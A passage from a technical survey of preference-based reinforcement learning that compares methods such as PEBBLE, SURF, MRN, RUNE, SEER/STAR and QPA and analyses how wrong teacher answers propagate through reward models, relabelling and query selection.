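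A drawback of a warm start is that the reward model at first rates very novel states highly, and a robot in the middle of an unusual fall may be in such a state. The comparisons have to correct this, which is slowest when they are few or often wrong. A warm start also doesn't deal with wrong answers. Without a filter for suspect answers, it raised the average Walker return at 30% errors only from 431 to 483, well within the variation between runs. Its other purpose is to give such a filter a usable reward model from the first session.

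### Learning the environment from recordings

Yang and colleagues' method, FB-PbRL, takes learning before the first comparison much further. It works offline, so the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't practise. For the control-suite tasks, the recordings are 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps for each environment, collected by an agent that explored without any task.

Before using any comparisons, the method learns what tends to follow each action. The successor measure of a policy is the expected number of future visits to each state after a given action in a given state, with a visit $t$ steps ahead counting as $\gamma^t$. Multiplying each state's count by its reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value. Because this calculation keeps the environment's behaviour separate from the reward, the method can learn that behaviour without knowing the reward.

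Two networks store this knowledge in compressed form. The backward network $B$ turns each state into a vector of 50 or 100 numbers. The forward network $F$ produces a vector of the same length from a state, an action and a third vector $z$, which specifies the task. The product of the two networks' outputs approximates the successor measure of the best policy for task $z$, and the Q-value is simply

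$$Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)^{\top} z$$

Comparisons then have to determine only $z$, a far smaller job than training a reward network. Let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be the averages of $B$ over the states in the two segments. If the reward is a linear function of $B$, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{z^{\top} b_A}}{e^{z^{\top} b_A} + e^{z^{\top} b_B}}$$

With $B$ fixed, the loss is convex in $z$, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The full method adjusts both networks along with $z$, because networks trained for every possible task may represent the current one poorly, but this removes the guarantee.

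With 2,000 comparisons and no added errors, the full method averaged 847 over four Quadruped tasks, the version that only searches for $z$ averaged 663, and OPRL, the best competing method, averaged 631. Yang and colleagues also trained a variant for three million steps, using an ordinary reward model for the last two million, and it averaged 714. The full method's networks were pretrained for three million steps before fine-tuning began, so its lead over this variant may reflect longer training as well as better use of the comparisons. In a separate test with less varied segments, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%.

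The method needs fewer comparisons but more computing. For four Walker tasks, it took 68.5 hours of graphics processor time, compared with 44 for OPRL, although its 18.5 hours of pretraining can be reused for further Walker tasks. Its performance also depends on what the recordings contain. In a maze with four rooms, agents scored 927 when the goal was in the top-left room, where the recorded explorer had always started, but 6 when it was in the bottom-right room, which the explorer had rarely visited.

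When Yang and colleagues added errors to the scripted answers, FB-PbRL still outperformed all the competing methods on Quadruped at a noise ratio of 20%. As the ratio approached 50%, FB-PbRL lost some of its lead over DPPO, a method that learns a policy from comparisons without a reward model.

How to interpret the shrinking lead depends on how the noise changed the answers. If it reversed half of them, the answers contained no information about the task, and any advantage in learning from them had to vanish. The paper's main text describes this kind of reversal, but an appendix describes a milder procedure that turns a corrupted answer into either its reverse or a tie. If those two outcomes are equally likely, a noise ratio of 50% reverses only a quarter of the clear answers and leaves half of them correct. A shrinking lead would then be more informative, because correct answers would still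 outnumber wrong ones by two to one.

Under either procedure, the test compares whole methods, and DPPO differs from FB-PbRL in much more than its lack of pretraining. We therefore can't infer from the shrinking lead how errors affect the value of pretraining.

### Lost benefit or actual harm?

Testing whether exploration is still worthwhile with an unreliable teacher would require varying both whether the agent explores first and how often the teacher's answers are wrong, and none of the main experiments does this.

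| Experiment | With and without pretraining? | With different kinds or rates of error? |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Yes | No, the script is always correct |
| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref | No, every method explores first | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | No, every agent explores first | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Only by comparing different methods | Yes |

In the B-Pref experiments, both PEBBLE and Preference PPO often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, so exploration does not protect against wrong answers. No experiment that varies both exploration and errors has turned up. The closest is in *CANDERE-COACH* (2024), which studies learning from noisy feedback. With 40% errors, the method failed with 25 pretraining examples and succeeded with 30. But those examples trained a classifier to detect wrong feedback, which is different from exploring without a reward.

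The evidence therefore shows that pretraining can lose its benefit when answers are wrong, but not that it can leave the agent worse off than if it had never explored. In Cheng and colleagues' results for Walker with 500 comparisons, PEBBLE's average return was 749 at a 10% error rate, 490 at 20% and 230 at 30%. The return of 230 doesn't show whether exploring helped or hurt, because that depends on what an agent that skipped exploration would have scored at the same error rate. If that agent would have scored 150, exploring raised the return by 80 points, but if it would have scored 300, exploring lowered it by 70.

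Exploration increases the influence of correct and wrong answers equally. An answer about two near-identical clips changes the reward model very little, and exploration replaces such pairs with clearly different ones, on which an answer has more effect. The added damage from wrong answers is some reason to suspect harm, but exploration doesn't change the proportion of answers that are wrong. With uniform noise at 30%, 100 comparisons contain about 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones whether or not the agent has explored.

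With other teachers, exploring first might change how many mistakes they make. A teacher who errs mainly on close pairs should make fewer mistakes after exploration. There could be more mistakes if the teacher confuses vigorous movement with instability, because an agent seeking novelty is likely to move more vigorously.

Researchers could settle the question for uniform noise with just a scripted teacher. They could train agents with and without exploration, at error rates of 0% and 30%, on the same number of comparisons, and add a warm start as a further condition. In the meantime, exploring first is a reasonable default because it uses none of the teacher's time. A project can also save a copy of the policy before the first session and compare its behaviour with the agent's afterwards. If the agent has got worse, the saved copy can supply the clips for the next session.

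## Reusing old experience under a new reward

PEBBLE replaces the novelty rewards in its buffer when exploration ends, and replaces the stored rewards again after every later feedback session. This relabelling lets the agent keep learning from all its past experience, however often the reward model changes. It also means that an error in the latest reward model affects all of that experience.

### How relabelling works

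Each feedback session in PEBBLE starts the same sequence:

1. The teacher answers a batch of comparisons, which the program adds to all the earlier ones.
2. The reward model trains on the full set.
3. The program runs the new reward model on every transition in the replay buffer and overwrites the stored reward.
4. The agent resumes acting, and each new transition enters the buffer with a reward from the same model.
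5. SAC trains the Q-function and the policy on random samples from the whole buffer until the next session.

Relabelling needs no extra practice or answers, because the buffer already holds the states and actions that the reward model takes as input. It does need computing time, which grows with the size of the buffer.

In the earlier example, a stride's reward changes from −0.4 to +0.6. Suppose the Q-function assigns the next state a value of 20. Relabelling then raises the stride's training target from 19.4 (−0.4 + 0.99 × 20) to 20.4 (0.6 + 0.99 × 20).

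The stored reward changes immediately, but the Q-function takes longer to adjust because its estimate of 20 also comes from the old rewards. If the agent's whole gait consists of such strides, that estimate should eventually rise by 100. The new reward raises the target by only 1 at first, and the rest of the increase follows over many updates.

Lee and colleagues measured the benefit on Quadruped, with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per version. Adding relabelling to a version with neither relabelling nor exploration improved performance significantly. Adding exploration as well made learning faster and improved final performance further. Because they added exploration second, the test doesn't show what it would achieve without relabelling.

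The scripted teacher in this test was always right, which is the most favourable case for relabelling. With correct answers, each new reward model is likely to be better than the last, so there is little reason to keep the old rewards. When some answers are wrong, a feedback session can make the reward model worse, and the program will still replace every reward in the buffer with that model's predictions.

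### How far one answer reaches

In the Walker experiments by Cheng and colleagues with error rates below 20%, the teacher compared 500 pairs of 50-step segments, which contained at most 500 × 2 × 50 = 50,000 distinct steps. Each session had 50 comparisons, and sessions were 20,000 steps apart, so the buffer held about 190,000 transitions at the last one. The teacher had therefore seen at most 26% of the experience that the program then relabelled.

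The share of the buffer that the teacher has seen keeps falling as the agent practises, and is 10% once the buffer holds 500,000 transitions. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used only 100 comparisons on Cheetah, with a million training steps and a buffer large enough to keep them all. By the end of such a run, the teacher has seen at most 1% of the buffer.

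The reward model has to generalise from the segments the teacher saw to everything else. Suppose a wrong answer favours a clip in which the walker leans far forward, and no other comparison covers leaning. If a tenth of the 190,000 stored transitions involve a similar lean, the program may raise the reward of 19,000 transitions because of one answer about a 50-step clip.

An on-policy agent also gets all its rewards from the reward model, but it applies each version of the model to much less experience at a time. Lee and colleagues' Preference PPO agent on Walker trained on batches of 3,200 transitions, 100 from each of 32 copies of the environment.

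### From reward errors to value errors

An error in one reward also affects the values of the actions that lead up to it. The bound that Cheng and colleagues proved, $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, limits how large the total effect can be. To derive it, fix a policy and let $e_t = \hat r(s_t, a_t) - r(s_t, a_t)$ be the difference between the learned and the true reward $t$ steps ahead. The policy and the environment are the same under both rewards, so the two Q-values differ only by the discounted sum of these errors:

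$$Q_{\hat r}(s,a) - Q_r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t e_t\right]$$

The size of a sum can't exceed the sum of the sizes. If the average size of the error is at most $\delta$ at every future step, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left|Q_{\hat r} - Q_r\right| \le \delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

This assumes the policy encounters the same mix of situations throughout. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the average value error is at most 10.

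If rewards lie between −1 and 1, values lie between −100 and 100, so when an error of 0.1 in a reward becomes an error of 10 in a value, it is proportionally no larger. The error is still a problem because the policy chooses between actions by comparing their values, and those can differ by much less than 10, since one step often changes little of what follows.

The bound is a worst case, since errors of opposite sign partly cancel. If each error along one possible future is independently +δ or −δ with equal probability, their discounted sum has a standard deviation of $\delta/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, or about 7δ. A reward model that overrates every step by exactly δ makes every value 100δ too high, which reaches the bound. But this error does no harm in a task of fixed length, because it raises the value of every available action equally.

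Errors in the reward model are damaging when they persist for as long as the agent behaves in a certain way. Suppose the model overrates leaning by 0.1 per step and rates walking upright correctly. If walking upright truly earns 0.05 more per step than leaning, its long-run value is 5 higher. The error adds 10 to the value of always leaning, so leaning appears better by 5. Teachers with a consistent bias can cause such errors, and so can uniform noise if the few comparisons that cover leaning happen to be wrong.

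The bound's δ is an average over the situations the current policy encounters, not over the buffer or the clips the teacher saw. A reward model can therefore fit the comparisons well and still have a large δ once the policy has moved towards behaviour the model overrates. The bound also applies to any agent that learns from a reward model, including an on-policy one, so it is not evidence that relabelling makes errors worse.

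### Spreading mistakes and removing them

Relabelling should make an agent less sensitive to wrong answers. When better comparisons improve the reward model, relabelling removes the old model's errors from the whole buffer. Without it, those errors stay until the buffer discards the transitions.

Suppose wrong answers spoil the reward model at 100,000 steps and the next session, at 120,000 steps, repairs it. The table shows how much of the buffer has rewards from the spoiled model, assuming the buffer never discards anything.

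| Point in training | With relabelling | Without relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the bad session | 100% | 0% |
| Just before the next session | 100% | 17% |
| Just after the next session | 0% | 17% |
| After 1,000,000 steps | 0% | 2% |

Relabelling spreads the mistake to far more transitions, but only temporarily. The columns without relabelling also don't show that the remaining transitions have rewards from many other outdated models. The earliest of these models are probably the least accurate, since they learned from the fewest comparisons.

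A temporary mistake in the reward can still do lasting damage because the agent learns from it for 20,000 steps. If SAC makes one update per step and uses these experiments' locomotion batch size of 1,024 transitions, it draws about 20 million samples between the two sessions, or nearly 190 for every transition in the buffer. Correcting the stored rewards afterwards doesn't restore the policy, so the agent has to relearn what it lost.

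The repair also depends on later comparisons being more accurate. Relabelling changes the rewards but leaves the wrong answer in the set of comparisons, where it influences every later reward model. New correct answers can outweigh an accidental mistake, but they won't if the teacher makes the same mistake each time, as the Myopic teacher does.

The corrections stop when the comparisons run out. In the Walker example with 500 comparisons, the last session comes at about 190,000 steps, and any errors left in the reward model remain for the rest of training, which is about 81% of a million-step run.

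It is unknown which effect is larger in practice, because none of the papers in this section compares agents with and without relabelling when some answers are wrong. Lee and colleagues made the comparison only with correct answers. Cheng and colleagues included some wrong answers and removed parts of their method one at a time, but every version relabelled the buffer.

The missing experiment would be simple, because it only requires skipping step 3. It could use Cheng and colleagues' setup, with error rates of 0%, 10% and 30% and the same number of comparisons at each. The timing of the bad session should also vary, since later mistakes have fewer chances of being repaired, and those in the last session have none.

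Relabelling still seems the better default, because the evidence favours it when the answers are correct and because it can be undone. The states and actions in the buffer don't change, so running an earlier reward model over them restores the earlier rewards. This requires saving the reward model after each session and keeping a small set of trusted comparisons for testing the new model before it overwrites the stored rewards.

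### Values that are too high even without reward errors

A Q-function can overestimate values even when the rewards are right. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 9 or 11. The higher estimate is 11 three times out of four, so if the policy picks the action with the higher estimate, that estimate averages 10.5. Because the Q-function trains on its own estimates of later steps, this excess spreads to earlier ones. Experience in the buffer can correct it only for actions that the agent has tried.

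Bai and colleagues argue that overestimation and an inaccurate reward model make each other worse. With few comparisons, the reward model gives some behaviour too much reward, and the Q-function exaggerates its value further. The policy then moves towards that behaviour and produces poorer clips for the next session. Their method, SEER, keeps PEBBLE's relabelling and adds a second, more cautious value estimate, $\hat Q$, that uses only actions in the buffer. For puzzles with a small set of possible actions, the update is

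$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\left[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}(s')} \hat Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\hat p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the share of stored cases of taking action $a$ in state $s$ that led to state $s'$, and $\mathcal{A}(s')$ is the set of actions the agent has tried in $s'$. An ordinary Q-function would take the maximum over all actions, including untried ones. Bai and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, $\hat Q$ converges to values no higher than the ordinary optimal ones. The two are equal if the agent has tried every action in every state.

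A robot's actions vary continuously, so there SEER trains a network to estimate $\hat Q$ and replaces the maximum with a softer version:

$$\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\hat Q/\beta}\right]$$

(The paper prints $1/\beta$ outside the exponent, but the limits it gives are correct only with $1/\beta$ inside.) The average is over stored data. If two equally common actions have values of 10 and 4, their plain average is 7 and their maximum is 10. With β = 6, the paper's setting, the result is 7.7. A smaller β would bring it closer to 10.

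SEER then builds a reference policy that favours actions with a high $\hat Q$. It trains the agent's policy to maximise the ordinary Q-value minus a penalty for differing from that reference. Bai and colleagues call this policy regularisation.

SEER also smooths the teacher's answers by training the reward model towards (1 − λ, λ) instead of (1, 0), with λ = 0.05. With the original label, the loss keeps falling as the difference between the two reward sums grows, so the model can become ever more confident about a comparison it has already fitted. Smoothing limits this overconfidence because the loss is lowest at a difference of $\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, or about 2.9. However, it treats correct and wrong answers alike, and Cheng and colleagues found that the same amount of smoothing barely helped at a 30% error rate.

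### The follow-up to SEER

In *STAR*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combine the same two ideas but call the smoothing "preference margin regularisation". STAR appears to be SEER's successor, although they don't say so. All eight SEER authors are among STAR's nine, the theorem is the same, and the scores on fixed recordings are identical. The two papers therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence.

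The newer paper tests the two parts separately. It uses 100 comparisons each for Cheetah and Window Open, in which a robot arm opens a window, and 4,000 for Sweep Into.

| Version | Cheetah (return) | Window Open (success) | Sweep Into (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full STAR | 714 | 65% | 81% |
| Without margin regularisation | 609 | 50% | 60% |
| Without policy regularisation | 580 | 41% | 51% |
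| Without either | 492 | 10% | 42% |

Both parts help on all three tasks, and removing policy regularisation hurts performance more than removing the other part each time. Bai and colleagues don't give the variation between runs for these figures, so the order of the middle rows is less certain than the gap between the top and the bottom. They also found that λ could be smaller on tasks with more comparisons. That makes sense if smoothing mainly prevents the reward model from overfitting a small set.

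To measure overestimation, they averaged the Q-function's estimates over 10,000 states on Cheetah and compared the result with the discounted true reward that the policy then collected. The estimates were 7% too high for STAR, 25% for MRN and 32% for SURF, a method that trains the reward model partly on its own predictions. Part of each gap could come from a difference in scale between the two rewards, because the Q-function estimates learned reward, and comparisons don't fix the zero point of that reward.

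Bai and colleagues did not test SEER or STAR with deliberately wrong answers. In the experiments where agents could practise, a scripted teacher supplied correct answers. The experiments on fixed recordings used 100 to 1,000 real human comparisons per task. Some of those answers may well have been wrong, but neither paper reports an error rate. STAR averaged 59 on four maze tasks in these experiments, compared with 49 for Preference Transformer, an earlier method that used the same human answers. This result is encouraging for work with people, but it doesn't show how the performance of SEER or STAR changes as errors become more common.

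Policy regularisation could help with wrong answers by stopping the Q-function from exaggerating the errors they cause. It can't remove those errors, because $\hat Q$ learns from the same relabelled rewards. In the leaning example, the reward for every stored leaning transition is 0.1 too high, so $\hat Q$ is also 10 too high for a policy that always leans. Restricting the policy to stored actions keeps it close to what the agent has tried, but with 100 comparisons and a million transitions, the teacher has judged almost none of that behaviour.

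## Getting more from each comparison: model-made answers and selected questions

Because the teacher judges so little of what an agent does, several methods that build on PEBBLE try to learn more from the same number of answers. Some use the reward model to label extra comparisons, or reuse the teacher's answers to check what the agent has learned from them. Others choose more carefully which pairs the teacher sees. Most of the gains were measured with scripted teachers that never make mistakes, and each method fails in a different way when the teacher does make them.

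### Answers supplied by the reward model

The replay buffer can supply any number of pairs that the teacher has never seen. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, trained the reward model on such pairs too, with the model's own predictions as the answers. An answer of this kind is a pseudo-label. SURF leaves the rest of PEBBLE unchanged and repeats these steps while the reward model trains:

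1. Draw a batch of pairs that the teacher has answered, and four times as many that the teacher has not seen.
2. For each unseen pair, take the answer that the reward model considers likelier as the pseudo-label.
3. Ignore the pair unless the model gives that answer a probability above a threshold τ.
4. Crop all the segments slightly.
5. Adjust the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on both kinds of pair.

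Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability above τ requires a difference between the two predicted reward sums of more than

$$\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

The two segments' summed predicted rewards must differ by 4.6 for a threshold of 0.99, which Park and colleagues used on most tasks, and by 6.9 for 0.999, which they used on Cheetah, Window Open and Sweep Into. These thresholds are less strict than they sound because the sums run over 60 steps before cropping. A difference of 4.6 averages only 0.077 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1.

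Cropping produces more training examples from the teacher's own answers. For each pair of 60-step segments, the program picks one length between 45 and 55 steps, crops both segments to that length at random starting points, and keeps the original answer. One comparison can yield 1,441 different pairs of crops. The method assumes that the teacher would judge every crop the same. That is reasonable for a steady gait but less so if the robot falls in the last five steps, because many crops leave out the fall.

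Park and colleagues found that with 400 correct comparisons on Window Open, SURF matched an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE was far behind. They note that PEBBLE used 2,500 comparisons to solve this task in its original experiments, about six times as many, though this ratio is rough because it compares two separate sets of experiments. On Walker, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved on PEBBLE, and SURF's advantage was greatest with 50 or 100 comparisons.

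The gain was less consistent when another group ran the code. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested both methods with 100 comparisons and five runs per task in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. SURF's average return was 611 on Walker, well above PEBBLE's 389, but 462 on Cheetah, below PEBBLE's 521. The standard deviations were around 165 in all four cases, so the Cheetah result could easily be due to chance. It still suggests that pseudo-labels don't always help, even when the teacher is always right.

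### How one wrong answer becomes many

SURF's threshold removes predictions the reward model is uncertain about, but it can't remove confident mistakes, because the program has nothing to check the predictions against.

In the walker example, suppose one wrong answer leads the reward model to give leaning forward 0.1 more per step than walking upright. Over 60 steps the difference is 6, so the model gives the leaning segment a 0.9975 probability of being preferred, which passes a threshold of 0.99. With a budget of 100 comparisons, a Walker session has 10 answers, and SURF adds 100 unseen pairs for each, or 1,000 in total. If a tenth of the stored segments show leaning, 18% of random pairs contain one leaning and one upright segment, so the wrong answer would produce about 180 wrong pseudo-labels.

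The error can now feed on itself:

1. The reward model trains on the pseudo-labels, which widens the gap between leaning and walking upright.
2. The program relabels the buffer, so leaning earns more reward there too.
3. The policy leans more often, and more of the stored segments show it.
4. In the next round, more of the unseen pairs include a leaning segment, and the model answers them with even more confidence.

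Each pseudo-label has only a weak effect, however. At a difference of 6, its gradient is 0.0025, whereas a correct answer from the teacher about the same pair has a gradient of 0.9975, about 400 times as large. Once the difference falls below 4.6, these pairs no longer receive pseudo-labels. A few correct answers about leaning could therefore stop the process, but with only 100 comparisons in total, the teacher may never give any. SURF selects pairs on which three reward models disagree, so if all three have learned to favour leaning, it is unlikely to select pairs that test this.

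If the teacher reverses one answer in ten at random, no model can predict its answers with more than 90% accuracy, so higher confidence is suspicious. With plenty of comparisons about one distinction, the model's reward difference settles near 2.2, as in the earlier example, which is below the 4.6 needed for a pseudo-label. A difference above 4.6 can be legitimate when two segments differ in several ways, since the reward differences add up. Otherwise, the model has probably fitted a handful of answers too closely. Pseudo-labels would then come disproportionately from the parts of the task where a single wrong answer has the most influence.

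Park and colleagues tested different settings on Walker, using only correct answers. A threshold of 0.95 hurt performance, while values from 0.97 to 0.999 all worked. Using seven unseen pairs for each answered one was slightly worse than using four, apparently because the model overfitted to its own answers. A higher threshold should delay the spread of a mistake, and 0.999 would block the leaning pseudo-labels until the difference reached 6.9. Cropping is less of a concern because it multiplies correct and wrong answers alike, by up to 1,441.

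### Tuning rewards through the Q-function

In PEBBLE, the comparisons train the reward model, and the reward model's outputs train the Q-function. No step checks whether the Q-function agrees with the teacher, although the policy follows the Q-function. Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *Meta-Reward-Net* (2022), added such a check. The method, MRN, uses bi-level optimisation, in which one training problem sits inside another:

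1. In the inner problem, the Q-function makes an update using the current learned rewards.
2. In the outer problem, the program uses the updated Q-values in place of rewards to predict the teacher's answers, and computes the loss.
3. The program works out how a change in each learned reward would have changed that loss, and adjusts the reward model accordingly.

A simplified case shows how the third step works. Let the Q-function move a fraction α of the way towards its training target:

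$$Q' = Q + \alpha\left(\hat r + \gamma Q_{\text{next}} - Q\right)$$

Raising the learned reward $\hat r$ by 1 raises the updated value $Q'$ by α. If the teacher chose segment A and the updated Q-values give A a probability of $P_Q$, the gradient of the loss with respect to a reward in A is $\alpha(P_Q - 1)$. With α = 0.1 and $P_Q$ = 60%, this is −0.04, so the program raises the reward. The adjustment continues until the Q-values that guide the policy, not just the rewards, agree with the teacher's answers.

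This gives the reward model information that the ordinary loss does not provide. Two reward models can fit the comparisons equally well but lead to different Q-functions, and the outer problem favours the one whose Q-function also fits the comparisons. In the error-free results described earlier, MRN beat PEBBLE on three of four tasks, by the most on Hammer, and tied on the fourth.

The check uses the teacher's answers as its standard, so it can't identify a wrong one. In PEBBLE, a wrong answer affects the Q-function only through the rewards learned from the comparisons. MRN also adjusts those rewards to make the Q-function value the wrongly chosen segment more highly, because that lowers the outer loss. This may be why MRN fell behind PEBBLE on all four tasks in Cheng and colleagues' tests with wrong answers, though they didn't isolate the cause. An obvious thing to try would be using a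 small set of carefully checked comparisons for the outer problem.

### Exploring where reward models disagree

PEBBLE explores for novelty before the first comparison and then stops. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, extended exploration into the main phase with a method called RUNE. It trains three reward models on the same comparisons, with different initial weights and different random batches, and gives the agent a bonus for behaviour on which they disagree:

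$$r^{\text{total}}_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}} + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

Here $\hat r_{\text{mean}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the three predictions. If the models predict rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a movement, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.24. With an initial weight $\beta_0$ of 0.05, as in the experiments, the bonus starts at 0.012. The weight then decays, halving every 700 training steps at the fastest rate Liang and colleagues tried and every 69,000 at the slowest. The program recalculates the bonus for every stored transition when it relabels the buffer.

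Large disagreement usually means that few comparisons cover a kind of behaviour. The bonus leads the agent to practise that behaviour, which gives the teacher more examples of it to judge. The table shows Liang and colleagues' success rates on Meta-world tasks with an error-free teacher.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
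| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Door Close | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% |

RUNE is ahead in every row, but each figure is an average of only five runs. PEBBLE's standard deviation was 40 points on Door Close and on Sweep Into with 10,000 comparisons. Four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce the same spread, so each 20-point gain there may be due to a single run. Better evidence is that RUNE also learned faster than three exploration methods that reward novel or unpredictable states, after Liang and colleagues had tuned all of them. On Door Open, its learned reward was also closer to the true one.

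Wrong answers can raise or lower the disagreement between models. When a few comparisons about the same behaviour contradict each other, three networks with different starting points may resolve the contradiction differently. The agent then earns a bonus for going where the teacher was inconsistent. This could be useful if the errors are random, because further answers would settle the matter. But if the teacher can't judge that behaviour, the agent spends practice time on it and the new answers are no better. If the teacher is consistently biased, all three models learn the bias and stop disagreeing, so the agent gets no bonus for returning to that behaviour.

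### Choosing which pairs to show

A program can also make better use of the teacher's time by choosing the questions. Lee and colleagues compared several selection rules in the B-Pref benchmark:

- **Uniform sampling** picks pairs at random.
- **Disagreement sampling** draws a larger random batch and keeps the pairs for which several reward models' predicted probabilities vary most.
- **Entropy sampling** keeps the pairs for which one model's prediction is closest to 50%.
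- **Coverage sampling** keeps pairs that are as unlike one another as possible, so that the questions cover a wide range of behaviour.

They also tested coverage sampling in combination with each of the two rules based on uncertainty.

Disagreement sampling and entropy sampling can rank the same pair in opposite ways. If three models all predict 50%, entropy sampling ranks the pair first, but disagreement sampling ranks it last because the predictions don't vary. Those predictions may be correct, since the segments could be equally good. If the predictions are 10%, 50% and 90%, the models have learned different things from the same answers, and a new answer would show that at least one of them is wrong.

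Lee and colleagues tested the rules on Quadruped with PEBBLE, across the benchmark's scripted teachers, using budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons and ten runs. Disagreement and entropy sampling gave the best returns. Coverage sampling did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute. Lee and colleagues report this ranking for the whole experiment and don't discuss whether it changes when teachers make mistakes.

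They also varied the number of questions in each session while keeping the total constant. Doubling or halving the size of the first session made little difference on most tasks when the answers were correct. So for a fixed number of questions, the choice of pairs to show the teacher seems to matter more than exactly when they are shown.

### When the teacher is uncertain too

Choosing pairs about which the reward model is uncertain can lower the quality of the answers. The Stoc teacher answers wrongly 38% of the time when the true reward sums differ by 0.5, but only 5% of the time when they differ by 3. Suppose half of the candidate pairs differ by 0.5 and half by 3. Uniform sampling would give an error rate of 21%. A selection rule that filled 80% of the questions with the closer pairs would raise the rate to 31% with the same teacher.

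This may not happen early in training, because an untrained reward model is uncertain about easy and difficult pairs alike. As the model improves, more of the pairs it is still uncertain about are truly close. Entropy sampling is more likely than disagreement sampling to select these pairs, because a model that correctly predicts a near-tie gives each option a probability near 50%.

How much such a question is worth depends on the model and on the teacher. If the model gives a probability $p$ that A is better and the teacher errs with probability ε, the teacher will pick A with probability

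$$q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon$$

The expected information about which segment is better is then $H(q) - H(\varepsilon)$, where $H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$. The table gives the result in bits, assuming the model's probability is well calibrated.

| Model's probability for A | True difference of 3 | True difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 0.17 | 0.01 |

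The best questions are ones the teacher can answer but the model can't. If the teacher also finds a pair difficult, asking about it is worth less than confirming an easy answer to which the model already assigns 95% probability. One entry in the top row is worth about 17 times as much as the other, but a selection rule based only on the model can't distinguish them.

The B-Pref experiments give some evidence that uncertainty sampling selects close pairs. Lee and colleagues counted how often the Equal teacher called a tie on Quadruped with a budget of 2,000 comparisons. It called more ties under disagreement and entropy sampling than under the other rules, yet the agents earned higher returns. They suggest that uncertain pairs are informative enough to make up for the ties. For this teacher a tie is a correct answer, and it trains the reward model to bring the two sums together. The Stoc teacher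 must pick one side of the same pairs and will often pick the wrong one, so uncertainty sampling may not have the same advantage with Stoc.

Letting the teacher decline to choose may be worthwhile. On Quadruped, agents learned more from the Equal and Skip teachers than from the Oracle, even though the Oracle always picked the better segment. When two segments are nearly equal, a forced choice can be correct and still exaggerate the difference, because the cross-entropy loss keeps pushing their predicted total rewards apart.

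### Asking about what the agent does now

A clear and informative comparison can still be of little use if it concerns behaviour that the agent has abandoned. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment. They found that on Walker and Cheetah, PEBBLE often selected segments that the current policy was unlikely to produce. Answers about such segments may improve the reward model overall without helping the agent improve its current behaviour. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is why elaborate selection rules often do little better than random choice.

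The bound on value errors from the previous section supports their argument, because its δ is an average over what the current policy does, so better accuracy on behaviour the policy has abandoned doesn't lower δ. Hu and colleagues prove a version of the bound with an extra term for the Q-function's approximation error.

Their remedy, QPA, draws questions at random from only the latest episodes. On the locomotion tasks it uses the last 10, whereas PEBBLE uses the last 100. Walker sessions are 20 episodes apart, so every question is about behaviour from after the previous session. QPA also takes half of the transitions in each training batch from those recent episodes and makes 20 crops of each comparison. The table shows average returns over five runs with correct answers.

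| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 |
| Walker | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
| Walker | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 |
| Cheetah | 60 | 301 | 379 | 529 |
| Cheetah | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 |
| Cheetah | 140 | 499 | 591 | 648 |

With 60 comparisons, QPA did better on both tasks than PEBBLE did with 100. The standard deviations are mostly between 60 and 200, so some of the smaller gaps between QPA and SURF are uncertain. Cropping and the extra practice on recent transitions account for part of QPA's lead, but adding the new selection rule alone to PEBBLE also improved PEBBLE's results considerably. When Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the entire buffer instead, performance declined. MRN did worse than QPA on most tasks, and Hu and colleagues note that the same selection rule is easy to add to MRN.

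However, recent segments may be harder to judge. On Walker, the true reward is at most 1 per step. Two 50-step segments from the current policy might average 0.80 and 0.79, a total difference of 0.5, and Stoc would get 38% of such pairs wrong. If the second segment instead showed a fall from early in training and averaged 0.10, the difference would be 35 and Stoc would almost never be wrong. But this easy pair teaches the agent very little, because the agent stopped falling long ago and still has to learn what distinguishes the segments in the difficult pair.

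QPA might therefore suffer more than uniform sampling when the teacher struggles with close pairs. It should keep more of its advantage when the noise is uniform, because the error rate is then the same for every pair. Hu and colleagues used only an error-free scripted teacher, so neither prediction has been tested yet. A project could reduce the risk by taking both segments from recent episodes but choosing pairs that look clearly different.

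### Avoiding pairs that people can't tell apart

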